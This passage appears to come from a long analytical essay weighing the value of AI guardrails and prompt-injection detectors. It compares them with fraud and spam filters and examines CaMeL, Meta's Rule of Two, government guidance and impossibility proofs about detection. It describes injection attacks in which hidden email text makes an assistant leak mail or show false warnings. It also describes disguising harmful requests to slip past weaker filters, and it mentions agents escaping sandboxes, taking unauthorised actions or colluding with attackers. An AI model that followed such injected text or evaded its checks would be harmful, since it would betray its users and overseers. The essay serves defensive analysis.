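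The £1.68 billion figure is uncertain. It may be too high, because a thief whose £100 purchase fails four times and succeeds on the fifth try could appear in the totals as £400 stopped and £100 lost, even though the thief only wanted £100 and got it. It may also be too low, since criminals would attempt far more fraud against banks that blocked nothing. Classifiers also weren't responsible for all of the prevention, because banks use one-time passcodes and trained branch staff too. Counterfeit card fraud has fallen since 2008 because chips made cards much harder to copy, and chips are closer to Willison's complete fix for SQL injection than to a better detector.

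The banks' continued use of fraud filters is also evidence that the filters are worth the money. According to UK Finance, banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised fraud, so they pay when a filter misses one. They also pay for the fraud team and lose business when a customer gives up on a declined card. They can see all three costs in their own accounts, which gives them every reason to drop a filter that doesn't pay for itself. A business that buys a guardrail for its chatbot usually has much less information about whether it is worth the price.

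Criminals adapted to the banks' defences by moving towards many small thefts, and the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The number of cases reached a record 3.78 million, 44% more than in 2018, while the money lost was 11% lower. The defences therefore seem to be holding if judged by the money lost, but not if judged by the number of successful attacks. More people had the worry and inconvenience of a stolen card, even if nearly all of them got their money back.

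The share of fraud that banks stop has hardly changed since. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that banks stopped £810.5 million and lost £343.5 million in the first half of 2026, so they again stopped 70%. The share was also 70% a year earlier.

### Where the fraud went

The strongest objection to the banks' figures is that fraud may move elsewhere when filters block it. Unauthorised losses fell by £41 million, or 5%, in 2025. But losses from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment, rose by 19% that year, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. That £92 million increase is more than twice the saving. In the first half of 2026, Business Quarter reports, authorised losses rose by another 22% while unauthorised losses fell by 2%. A filter designed to detect payments the customer didn't make has little to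 detect when the customer makes the payment with the right phone and passcode.

Jonathan Frost, a director at BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, describes the change as criminals "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people". If he is right, some of the £1.68 billion wasn't really saved, because the same criminals took it by another route.

The yearly totals give this account only modest support. If criminals simply moved from one type of fraud to the other, one total should tend to rise when the other falls. Between 2020 and 2025 that happened in two years out of five. Both totals fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024. Authorised losses were also slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025. The timing is unreliable too, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, and UK Finance counts a loss in the year the bank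 confirms it. Some of the 2025 increase therefore comes from scams that began earlier.

The evidence is better within authorised fraud. Some of these scams redirect a payment that the victim meant for someone else, for instance by impersonating a bank or sending a false invoice. Banks can warn customers about them and check that the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed. Losses from this group fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. In other scams the money goes where the victim intends, to a seller with no goods or a fund that doesn't exist, so the name check doesn't catch them. Those losses rose from about £200 million to £437 million over the same period. Displacement towards scams that the banks' checks miss would produce this pattern. But the figures don't prove that the same criminals moved, and social media advertising has also made fake investments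 easier to sell.

Displacement cancels only part of the benefit. Even if all £576 million of authorised fraud in 2025 came from criminals whom the filters had turned away, that would be about a third of the £1.68 billion that the banks stopped.

But the total amount stolen is a poor guide to who gets hurt. The average unauthorised case cost £184, and the bank almost always refunded it. The average authorised case cost about £2,320, and victims got back 61% of the money overall. For investment scams, the average was nearly £14,900, with 48% returned. Displacement on this scale moves losses from banks, which can absorb them, towards people who may lose their savings. The consumer group Which? pointed to a sharp rise in scam payments to foreign accounts and between accounts at the same bank, neither of which the mandatory refund scheme covers.

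UK Finance has an interest here because it wants technology and telecommunications companies to help pay for fraud prevention, and it stresses that two-thirds of authorised cases start online. That is a reasonable point, but it also shows why a filter's owner shouldn't be the only judge of its value, since a bank can benefit from a filter that leaves its customers facing a worse kind of crime.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

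Researchers can count only the misses that someone notices, so most published catch rates are too high. In the Montreal trial, for example, the antivirus missed 20 threats. Users reported one, and the researchers found the other 19 in their monthly inspections. If they had relied on the product's log and users' complaints, they would have counted 95 catches and one miss, a catch rate of 99%. Including the misses found by inspection lowered the rate to 83%. Even that may be too high, because the researchers could find only what their own tools could detect.

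Users did not reliably notice when their antivirus had missed a threat. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues asked people in this position whether their laptop had behaved strangely, and seven said no while eight said yes. Users whose antivirus had missed something rated its protection at 7.1 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. This slightly supports Schulhoff's worry about overconfidence, since people whose protection had failed mostly still trusted it.

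How much this problem matters depends on whether the attack can succeed unnoticed. Spam can't, because people have to see an advertisement before they buy anything, and Gmail users would know if they were getting 20 spam messages a day, whatever rate Google published. A fraudulent card payment appears on a statement within weeks. Other kinds of fraud take longer to surface or never reach the payment totals. In the first half of 2026, cases of unauthorised payment fraud fell by 17%, but organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database, a record for the period (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*). Account takeovers and identity fraud drove the increase.

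A successful prompt injection can go unnoticed. An assistant can forward a month of email to a stranger and still produce the summary its user asked for, giving the user no reason to look further. A guardrail's record of blocked attacks and customer complaints would then omit the attack, just as the antivirus log in Montreal omitted infections that were found only when the laptops were inspected.

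### Which of these conditions guardrails share

Spam filters, antivirus programs and fraud scores are useful despite their misses because four conditions usually hold. A single miss does little damage, someone can refund the loss or repair the damage, defenders find out about misses quickly, and they protect so many people that an attack on one helps them protect the rest. Each condition sometimes fails even in these fields. A missed phishing message can expose a company's customer records, and an investment scam can go undetected for years. The conditions hold much less consistently for language-model guardrails.

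For the low-risk chatbots that Schulhoff describes, a missed attack usually costs less than the average card fraud. A miss can cost more when an assistant has access to a person's inbox and bank account. Banks cap the loss from a missed fraud by limiting the amount of a card payment or transfer, but an assistant has such a limit only if its owner sets one.

Of the conditions that make fraud scoring useful, the ability to refund losses carries over least well to AI guardrails. A bank can refund a customer £132, which leaves the customer roughly where they started, although the criminal keeps the money. A disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has read a private email or a user has learned how to make a dangerous chemical. Some damage by AI agents is reversible, such as a deleted file with a backup or a purchase that a shop will take back. For those tasks, a guardrail with a moderate miss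 rate could be as worthwhile as a fraud score.

The comparison is more mixed for feedback. Gmail's users report spam because they dislike it, and Wen credits a new model with reviewing 1,000 times more of these reports a day than before. Wen also expects spammers to adjust and launch a second wave of attacks each holiday season, and Gmail to adjust in turn. When a guardrail misses a jailbreak, the person who sees the miss is the attacker, who won't report it because they wanted it to happen. The victim of a prompt injection may never know about it. But a company that runs a language model on its own computers can keep records of the conversations, subject to its privacy rules, and search them again when it learns about a new attack, whereas a bank has no record of the phone call in which a swindler talked a customer into a transfer. Guardrail operators could therefore get faster feedback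 than banks do on scams, if they look for misses as the Montreal researchers did.

The fourth condition holds for prompt injection and partly fails for jailbreaks. When an attacker sends the same malicious email to thousands of AI assistants, the operator can learn from the first few and protect the others, as Gmail does. Every block also reduces the takings of an attacker who is trying to steal from as many people as possible. But someone who wants dangerous information needs to get it only once, from any capable model. A bank that stops a fraudulent payment has protected that customer's money even if the thief succeeds at another bank the next day, whereas an AI company whose guardrail blocks a dangerous request has at most delayed the person if a competitor's model answers it.

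## The case for limiting what a missed attack can do

A bank's cap on transfers limits losses even when its fraud filter misses a theft. Some security engineers want similar limits on AI agents. They assume that an attacker will eventually get past the detector, and they design the system so that the attacker gains little by doing so. If they succeed, an occasional miss does little damage, so the number of possible attacks hardly matters.

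Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox and send mail. A stranger's message contains hidden instructions to forward a month of private mail to an outside address, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt injection, and the user then asks for a summary of the day's messages. In an ordinary assistant, the language model receives the request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text. It has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. If the detector misses the hidden instructions and the model follows them, the assistant sends the private mail to the outside address.

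The simplest fix is to remove the assistant's ability to send mail. It could still write summaries, but it couldn't reply to anyone. It is harder to let the assistant send mail for its user but not for the stranger.

### How CaMeL handles the stranger's message

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the assistant's work between two language models and an ordinary program. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can only return values such as a name or a summary. The program, an interpreter, runs the plan and is the only part that can call tools such as "send email".

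The plan for the summary has three steps: fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show the result. None of these steps sends anything, and the stranger can't add a step that does, because the model that writes the plan never reads the stranger's text. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an injection can only alter the value of a variable, which in this case is the summary.

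A request that involves sending is more difficult. Suppose the user says, "Find Bob's address in my latest email and send him the budget." The plan might be:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and accept only text in the form of an email address.
3. Send the budget to that address.

The plan now includes a legitimate sending step. Hidden text in the email could make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the interpreter would then send the budget to the wrong person while still following the plan. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 and says he didn't know about this flaw until the CaMeL paper described it.

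CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and any value derived from an untrusted one is untrusted too. Bob's supposed address came from an email, so it carries the email's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that takes the tool, the values and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending mail might allow addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other.

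No step in this process depends on whether the email looks like an attack, so rewording it doesn't help the stranger. In that respect, CaMeL resembles the parameterized queries that Willison cites as a complete fix for SQL injection.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and that a value derived from it can't reach a tool unless the policy allows it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL trusts the user's own request and the output of some tools, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes a malicious message into the request. The guarantee also depends on the policies and the interpreter being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

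The guarantee also doesn't cover the summary's content. The stranger's hidden text could cause the summary to include a false warning that the user's bank wants them to call a certain number. CaMeL always allows the user to see a summary, so it would display the warning, and the user might call the number.

Schulhoff's article contains another criticism, which he has since corrected. He wrote that CaMeL chooses the assistant's permissions from the user's request before it starts work. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant would get permission to read mail but not to send it, which is safe. But if the user asked it to forward all operational emails to a chief of staff, it would need both permissions, and Schulhoff argued that hidden text could then make it leak data by sending mail. On 10 February 2026 he added a note saying that this mischaracterised the original CaMeL and that the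 attack doesn't work against it. CaMeL's plan would take the recipient from the user's request, so hidden text could at most affect which messages the chief of staff received.

### How much work gets done

CaMeL's developers write that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated office, travel and banking tasks and plants injections in the material the agent reads. Researchers who have rerun CaMeL agree about its security but report that it fails many of the tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on.

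Both papers present competing systems, which completed about twice as many tasks in the same tests, so their researchers had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. An automated benchmark may have nobody to approve an unusual recipient, so a task counts as a failure even if a real user could have approved it with one click. Still, *Kairos* (2026), from a third group, found much the same. CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks, while an agent with no defence completed 82.7%.

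A low attack rate is easy to achieve by getting less done. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacked runs for each:

| Defence | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 4.3% |
| Hardened prompt | 87.7% | 1.9% |
| The paper's own checks on actions | 79.7% | 0.5% |
| Tool filter | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The tool filter has the model choose which tools a task needs before it reads any untrusted data, which is close to what Schulhoff took CaMeL to be. It stopped every attack in 576 runs, but it also blocked three-quarters of the work. Those runs are still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.7%. CaMeL's zero rate of successful attacks follows from how its interpreter works rather than from a sample, as long as its assumptions hold.

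Newer designs sacrifice less of the agent's usefulness. *Kairos*, which enforces its rules where the agent's actions reach other systems, cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended agent. An owner who chose it over CaMeL would trade CaMeL's guarantee for a low measured attack rate, which might rise against an attacker who adapted to the system.

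### The Rule of Two

A team that can't build a custom interpreter can apply a cruder rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that make an agent dangerous in combination:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three in any one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

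Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties. Its owner could restrict it to messages from trusted senders, or keep it away from real data, which makes sense for testing but defeats the purpose of an inbox assistant. A third option is to let it read everything but send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For most users, only the third option leaves an assistant worth having. That option is similar to the CaMeL policy described above but much easier to set up.

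The rule is coarser than CaMeL because it is based on the agent's abilities, not the history of each piece of data. Those abilities would also be easy to miscount. An assistant that must ask before sending an email but can open any web page can still communicate, since a web address can carry a few lines of private text to whoever runs the site. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may not visit addresses it constructed itself.

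Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An agent with only two of the properties can still make mistakes or send spam, and a user may approve a bad action without reading it. Meta therefore also recommends detectors, including its own Prompt Guard, which was among those Nasr and colleagues beat.

### Advice from governments and OpenAI

The NCSC's advice also assumes that some attacks will succeed. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can fix this fault in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. He wants designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He likes the rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav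 Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An email assistant that opened a stranger's message could then do only what the stranger could do, which doesn't include reading the user's other mail. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

In May 2026 the NCSC and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published stricter guidance. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. One example it gives of excessive permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Taken literally, the advice would rule out most assistants that handle private mail. But the agencies also recommend prompt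 injection filters as one of several layers of defense, since controls on an agent's input can partially reduce many common risks.

The NCSC's most recent advice, dated 20 August 2026, followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, it recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, blocking network connections by default where possible, and making sure someone can stop the agent immediately. The advice is provisional, and formal guidance will replace it.

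OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published the same month, similarly argues that text an agent retrieves should never be enough to authorise an important action. OpenAI asks companies to work out each agent's "blast radius", the harm it could still do after every enforced control has worked, and to put controls close to what they protect, such as a spending limit in the payment system itself. A model that reviews an agent's actions can give useful advice, but OpenAI says it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. By that rule, a detector in the email example could warn about the stranger's message but couldn't be the only thing preventing the leak.

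### Where limits are hard to set

The most common objection is that the permissions that make an agent dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. Some designers of such limits accept this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper quoted by Willison (2025), describes designs that "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody to approve its actions.

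The difficulty grows when an agent can't know at the start what it will have to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches (points where the next step depends on what has happened so far), compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Each branch that depends on what is on the screen also gives an attacker some influence, because a misleading page can make the agent take a branch that the plan allows but the user didn't want.

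*Kairos* also did less well on open-ended tasks. In a second benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), where tasks change as the agent works, 1.7% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 37.8% against an undefended agent. It completed almost as many tasks as the undefended agent without attacks (51.7% versus 53.3%), but far fewer under attack (37.1% versus 55.5%). So the objection is right about open-ended work but much weaker for routine tasks, where the newer systems lose very little usefulness. The work of an assistant that answers known colleagues is closer to routine.

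Policies also take work to write. Schulhoff thinks most engineering teams lack the time or skill to set fine-grained permissions, and sometimes can't know in advance which ones a task will need. His February 2026 correction, about how CaMeL works and whether his attack would succeed, doesn't affect this complaint. The CaMeL paper also lists the burden of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them.

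The usual shortcut is to ask the user whenever the policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, but people who are asked all day start to click "yes" without reading. OpenAI adds that users may turn to less secure tools if the approved one hinders their work. A supplier can reduce the burden by writing one sensible policy for everyone. "Ask before sending to a new address" would suit most inboxes, and users who mostly write to the same people would seldom see the question, though staff who write to new customers all day would see it constantly.

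The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls that limit it and escape its isolated environment. But these controls are mostly ordinary software, so a programmer can fix a flaw in them more reliably than a flaw in a detector's training.

Limits on actions do not help when a user asks a model for dangerous knowledge, because the answer itself is the harm and the system has no later action to block.

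### What a detector adds behind the limits

Even if the email assistant can't send private mail to a stranger without approval, a detector can still help, because staff sometimes approve requests they should refuse. Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000 malicious messages a year, each message leads to a request for approval, and staff wrongly approve 2% of the requests. The company would have 20 leaks a year. A detector that stopped 70% of the messages would leave 300 requests and about 6 leaks, and staff who saw fewer requests might read them more carefully. The detector would prevent fewer leaks if the messages it missed were also the ones most likely to fool people.

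A detector can also catch attacks that break no rule, such as the false bank warning in the summary. No policy stops the assistant from showing text to its user, so a detector that reads the text may be the only automatic check on it.

Detectors also reduce how many tasks an agent completes, some far more than others. *CT0* (2026) tested three guards on an agent with 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 ordinary tasks. One guard cut the successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. Another cut them to 4, but the agent completed only 13. A fixed list of text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. An attacker who adapted would probably do better against all three guards, and David C specifically advises being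 wary of lists of known bad phrases.

Detectors and limits also alert operators to attacks. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so David C advises operators to record failed tool calls and respond to them. If the interpreter blocks an email to an unknown address, and a detector has flagged the message that the address came from, the operator knows which message to remove from everyone else's inbox. Without limits, the operator might not notice the attack until data has leaked.

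The same records serve as evidence after an incident. OpenAI recommends logging who started each task, what the agent did and where, which approvals it received and what changed, so that investigators can tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. An operator who learned of the stranger's address could then search for every message sent to it. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that some prompt will always defeat a guardrail. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he likewise gives priority to limiting damage and recovering quickly, but still wants operators to keep updating their guardrails.

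Limiting the damage also allows the detector to be less strict. When an assistant is unrestricted, any miss could do serious harm, so its owner may set the threshold so low that the detector blocks a good deal of legitimate mail. If a miss usually leads only to a refused action or a request for approval, the owner can raise the threshold and accept more misses to get fewer false alarms, or let the detector flag suspicious messages without blocking them.

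## What the impossibility proofs show about detectors

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) offers a mathematical proof that some prompt will always defeat a guardrail. Other researchers have proved that no program can recognise every computer virus, and that a filter much weaker than the language model it protects can be unable to tell attacks from ordinary requests. These results seem to give the strongest possible support for calling detectors worthless, because a proof would also apply to detectors that nobody has built yet.

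A detector that blocks everything misses no attacks, however many are possible, so an infinite number of possible attacks can't by itself force a detector to miss one. Detectors risk misses only because they have to let legitimate use through. A valid impossibility proof must therefore use that requirement, or else prove something weaker than "every detector misses an attack".

### Cohen's contradictory virus

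Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a detector could read any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus, which he defined as a program that infects other programs. Suppose that such a detector exists, and call it D. Cohen then describes a program that does the following:

1. Run D on this very program.
2. If D returns "not a virus", infect another program.
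3. If D returns "virus", infect nothing.

Suppose a program runs a detector, D, on itself and infects another program only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another one, so D is wrong again. No detector can be right about every program, because a program like this can be built around any detector. Adding that program to a blocklist doesn't help, because the detector with the longer blocklist is a new detector, and someone can build a new program around it.

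Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same result through the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If someone attaches an infection step to the end of a harmless program, the combination is a virus if and only if the harmless program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

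Neither proof determines whether the detector's error is a miss or a false alarm. A detector that blocks everything returns "virus" for Cohen's program, which then infects nothing, so the error is a false alarm. The same is true of any detector that blocks whatever it can't work out in time. Cohen also wrote that for any detection scheme, some virus can circumvent it, but his proof doesn't show this. A company that runs only programs its staff have checked has a detector that misses no viruses, as long as the staff made no mistakes, but it blocks every other program until someone has checked it.

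Cohen's proof also doesn't cover every type of detector, because it requires an input that can run the detector and act on the result. A card payment can't run a fraud detector and then change whether it is fraudulent based on the result, and an advertisement in an email can't do the equivalent with a spam filter. The proof therefore gives banks and email providers no reason to expect misses, though they may have other reasons to expect them.

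The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that on a real computer, a detector could in theory simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, in which case it would repeat itself forever. But even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Perfect detection on such a machine is therefore possible in principle but useless in practice, and attacks that are possible in principle can be just as impractical.

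Cohen considered whether a detector could judge programs by their behavior instead of their code, and thought this would fail too. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run) may compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition, even though it is legitimate. Evans is more hopeful. He writes that a monitor that observes a running program and interrupts malicious actions could be perfect in theory, if anyone could define malicious actions precisely without also ruling out useful ones. The monitor's task is simpler than that of Cohen's detector because it doesn't require prediction. The monitor can wait until the program tries to change a file and then apply a rule, much as CaMeL's interpreter does when an assistant tries to send an email, though someone still has to write that rule.

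In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) replace virus detection with a form of risk assessment and report that a program can do this for a large class of program behaviours.

Cohen didn't conclude that detectors were worthless. In the same text, he suggested setting a threshold for suspicious activity and accepting both false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. He expected attackers who knew the threshold to stay below it, but thought this might at least slow their viruses down.

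### Vassilev's unprovable sentence

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev set out to extend this result to guardrails. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, announced the proof in June 2026 and concluded that some prompt can always get an AI system to disregard its rules and that "it's just a matter of finding it".

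Vassilev starts with a policy, Π, and the set Γ of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". He models the guardrail as a checker, C(T, p), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. In Theorem 2, he considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, and states that for any checker, some true statement T has no proof p for which C(T, p) = 1. Theorem 3 extends this to real systems, whose context window limits the length of a prompt. He infers from these theorems that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

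The unprovable truth in Vassilev's proof is about how far a prompt can be compressed. It states that "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a number of bits. The inference would be reasonable if the unprovable truth were "this prompt is an attack". Vassilev gives a statement like that as an example before the theorem, but his proof doesn't use it.

The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

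1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so infinitely many prompts in it need a longer program, and the statement is true of them.
2. Now write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some x needs more than n bits. The search program then prints that x.
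3. The search program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. If it ever printed an x, a program shorter than n bits would have printed a prompt that needs more than n bits, which is a contradiction. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

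For example, if the fixed part took 10,000 bits and n were a million, the search program would be about 10,020 bits long. It couldn't print a prompt that requires a program of more than a million bits.

The argument establishes a limit on what the checker can prove about compression, but it doesn't show that any prompt gets past the guardrail. Vassilev defines Γ as containing the prompts that the guardrail blocks, so every x in the proof is a blocked prompt. If Γ also included forbidden prompts that the guardrail fails to recognise, the search program, which has to go through the members of Γ, would have to identify every forbidden prompt up to a given length, and so would already be a perfect detector.

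Theorem 2 applies even to the checker in a guardrail that blocks every prompt. There are truths about compression that this checker can't verify, yet no prompt gets through. A single rule that refuses every prompt is finite and robust, which contradicts Vassilev's statement, quoted by NIST, that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". Such a rule is useless, but the proof doesn't include usefulness as a condition.

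Theorem 3 also has a problem in one of the two cases Vassilev considers. If programs of n bits or fewer can print every blocked prompt, his statement about x is false. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker is supposed to reject false statements, and the theorem requires a true one.

If some blocked prompt needs a program longer than n bits, the proof uses the search argument again. That argument works only if the search program, which contains the checker, is shorter than n bits. A context window of a million tokens holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, and no prompt needs a program much longer than itself, so n can't be much larger than 32 million. A guardrail with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, about 500 times as much as the longest prompt. A search program that contains this guardrail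 is longer than n bits, so there is no contradiction.

Vassilev's conclusion may still be true, and he has a better argument for it earlier in the paper, where he discusses ambiguity. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and the guardrail may be unable to distinguish them. A guardrail that must allow the request from the historian and the student will sometimes allow it from the thief. This argument passes the block-everything test because it depends on legitimate use, but it is an informal argument about language, and Gödel's theorem does not strengthen it.

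He also concedes that his proofs don't show attackers how to construct a prompt. An attack that worked against an old policy may fail against a new one, so adding rules makes the attacker's task harder. He advises continuing to update guardrails, which suggests he doesn't think the infinite supply of attacks makes them worthless.

### A filter weaker than the model it protects

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads each prompt before an untrusted language model does. Theorem 1 proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, G, there is a source of attacks, G′, and a language model, M′, that gives harmful answers to those attacks. G′ and M′ can be chosen so that no filter significantly faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

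The result depends on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that the filter has to be smaller and quicker than the model. An attacker can therefore disguise a harmful request so that recovering it takes more computation than the filter can do, but no more than the model can. The filter lets the disguised request through as an ordinary one, and the model recovers the harmful request and answers it.

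It is less clear how large the gap between the filter's computing and the model's has to be. If the model takes t steps for each token, the formal theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1 that Ball and colleagues don't specify. If t is 10^12, the limit is a millionth of the model's computing when ε = 0.5 and about 6% when ε = 0.9. An operator whose filter uses a tenth as much computing as the model can't tell from the theorem whether the filter is too weak.

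In *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model. They argue that an equally capable filter could replace the untrusted model, and that the operator would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy, which is the original problem again. Both points are fair, but an operator could still pay for an equally capable filter, which this theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem also doesn't cover a detector that reads the model's internal activity, because the filter in the proof sees only the prompt. Such a detector could look for the harmful request after the model had recovered it from the prompt.

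The theorem also requires the filter to accept harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues impose this condition "to avoid triviality", since a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack. Because the filter can't distinguish these attacks from harmless prompts, it blocks nearly the same share of each. If it stops 90% of the attacks, it also stops about 90% of the harmless prompts, and the operator would do about as well by blocking nine prompts in ten at random.

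The theorem also requires the harmless prompts to be varied, because the attacker conceals the attack in the choice of prompt. A bank's chatbot that accepted only 20 fixed questions would leave less than 5 bits of choice in each message, which is too little to conceal an attack. A few operators could avoid the theorem this way, but most couldn't, because most people want to type their own questions.

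The proof also relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can seal quickly but that anyone else can open only after a long series of steps. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that the standard puzzle has no shortcut, though Ball and colleagues cite decades of experience in its favour. A quantum computer could break it, but newer puzzles use mathematics that may resist quantum computers. This assumption is probably the least doubtful of the theorem's conditions.

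The theorem's setup differs most from a real chatbot in its model, M′, a program specially constructed to inspect every prompt for a hidden request and answer any it finds. On ordinary prompts, M′ almost always behaves exactly like the model it replaced. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be "contrived". Gluch and colleagues are more explicit, saying that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. It shows that a weak filter can't be relied on when the attacker and the model are working together.

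Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the results when it reports that they should hold for any filter-based system. A company that trained its own model has little reason to think that the model cooperates with attackers. A company that downloaded a model from a stranger has more reason to worry. The theorem is directly relevant to that case, since no filter that uses little compute would make a model like M′ safe.

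Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real attacks before. Their example is a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. There is now some evidence for language models as well. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers used the gap in computing power to get forbidden answers past the filters on the commercial models Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The experiment makes the gap a practical concern, but it tested only the filters in use at the time, which their owners could strengthen, whereas the theorem covers every sufficiently weak filter.

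An operator can also check the model's answers. If a prompt disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a poem, the answer may still contain recognisable instructions. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters may be easier to design, but their Theorem 4 shows that these filters also have limits. For every model M, there is a model M′ and a standard of harm such that M′ produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

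Theorem 4 is more general than Theorem 1 because it covers filters stronger than the model, but it is more artificial because the proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model, and the harm is by design very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues suggest a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients as a realistic case. They say output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. How well a guardrail can block weapons recipes therefore depends largely on whether the answer is readable, and an operator could refuse to release unreadable answers.

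### Errors close to almost every input

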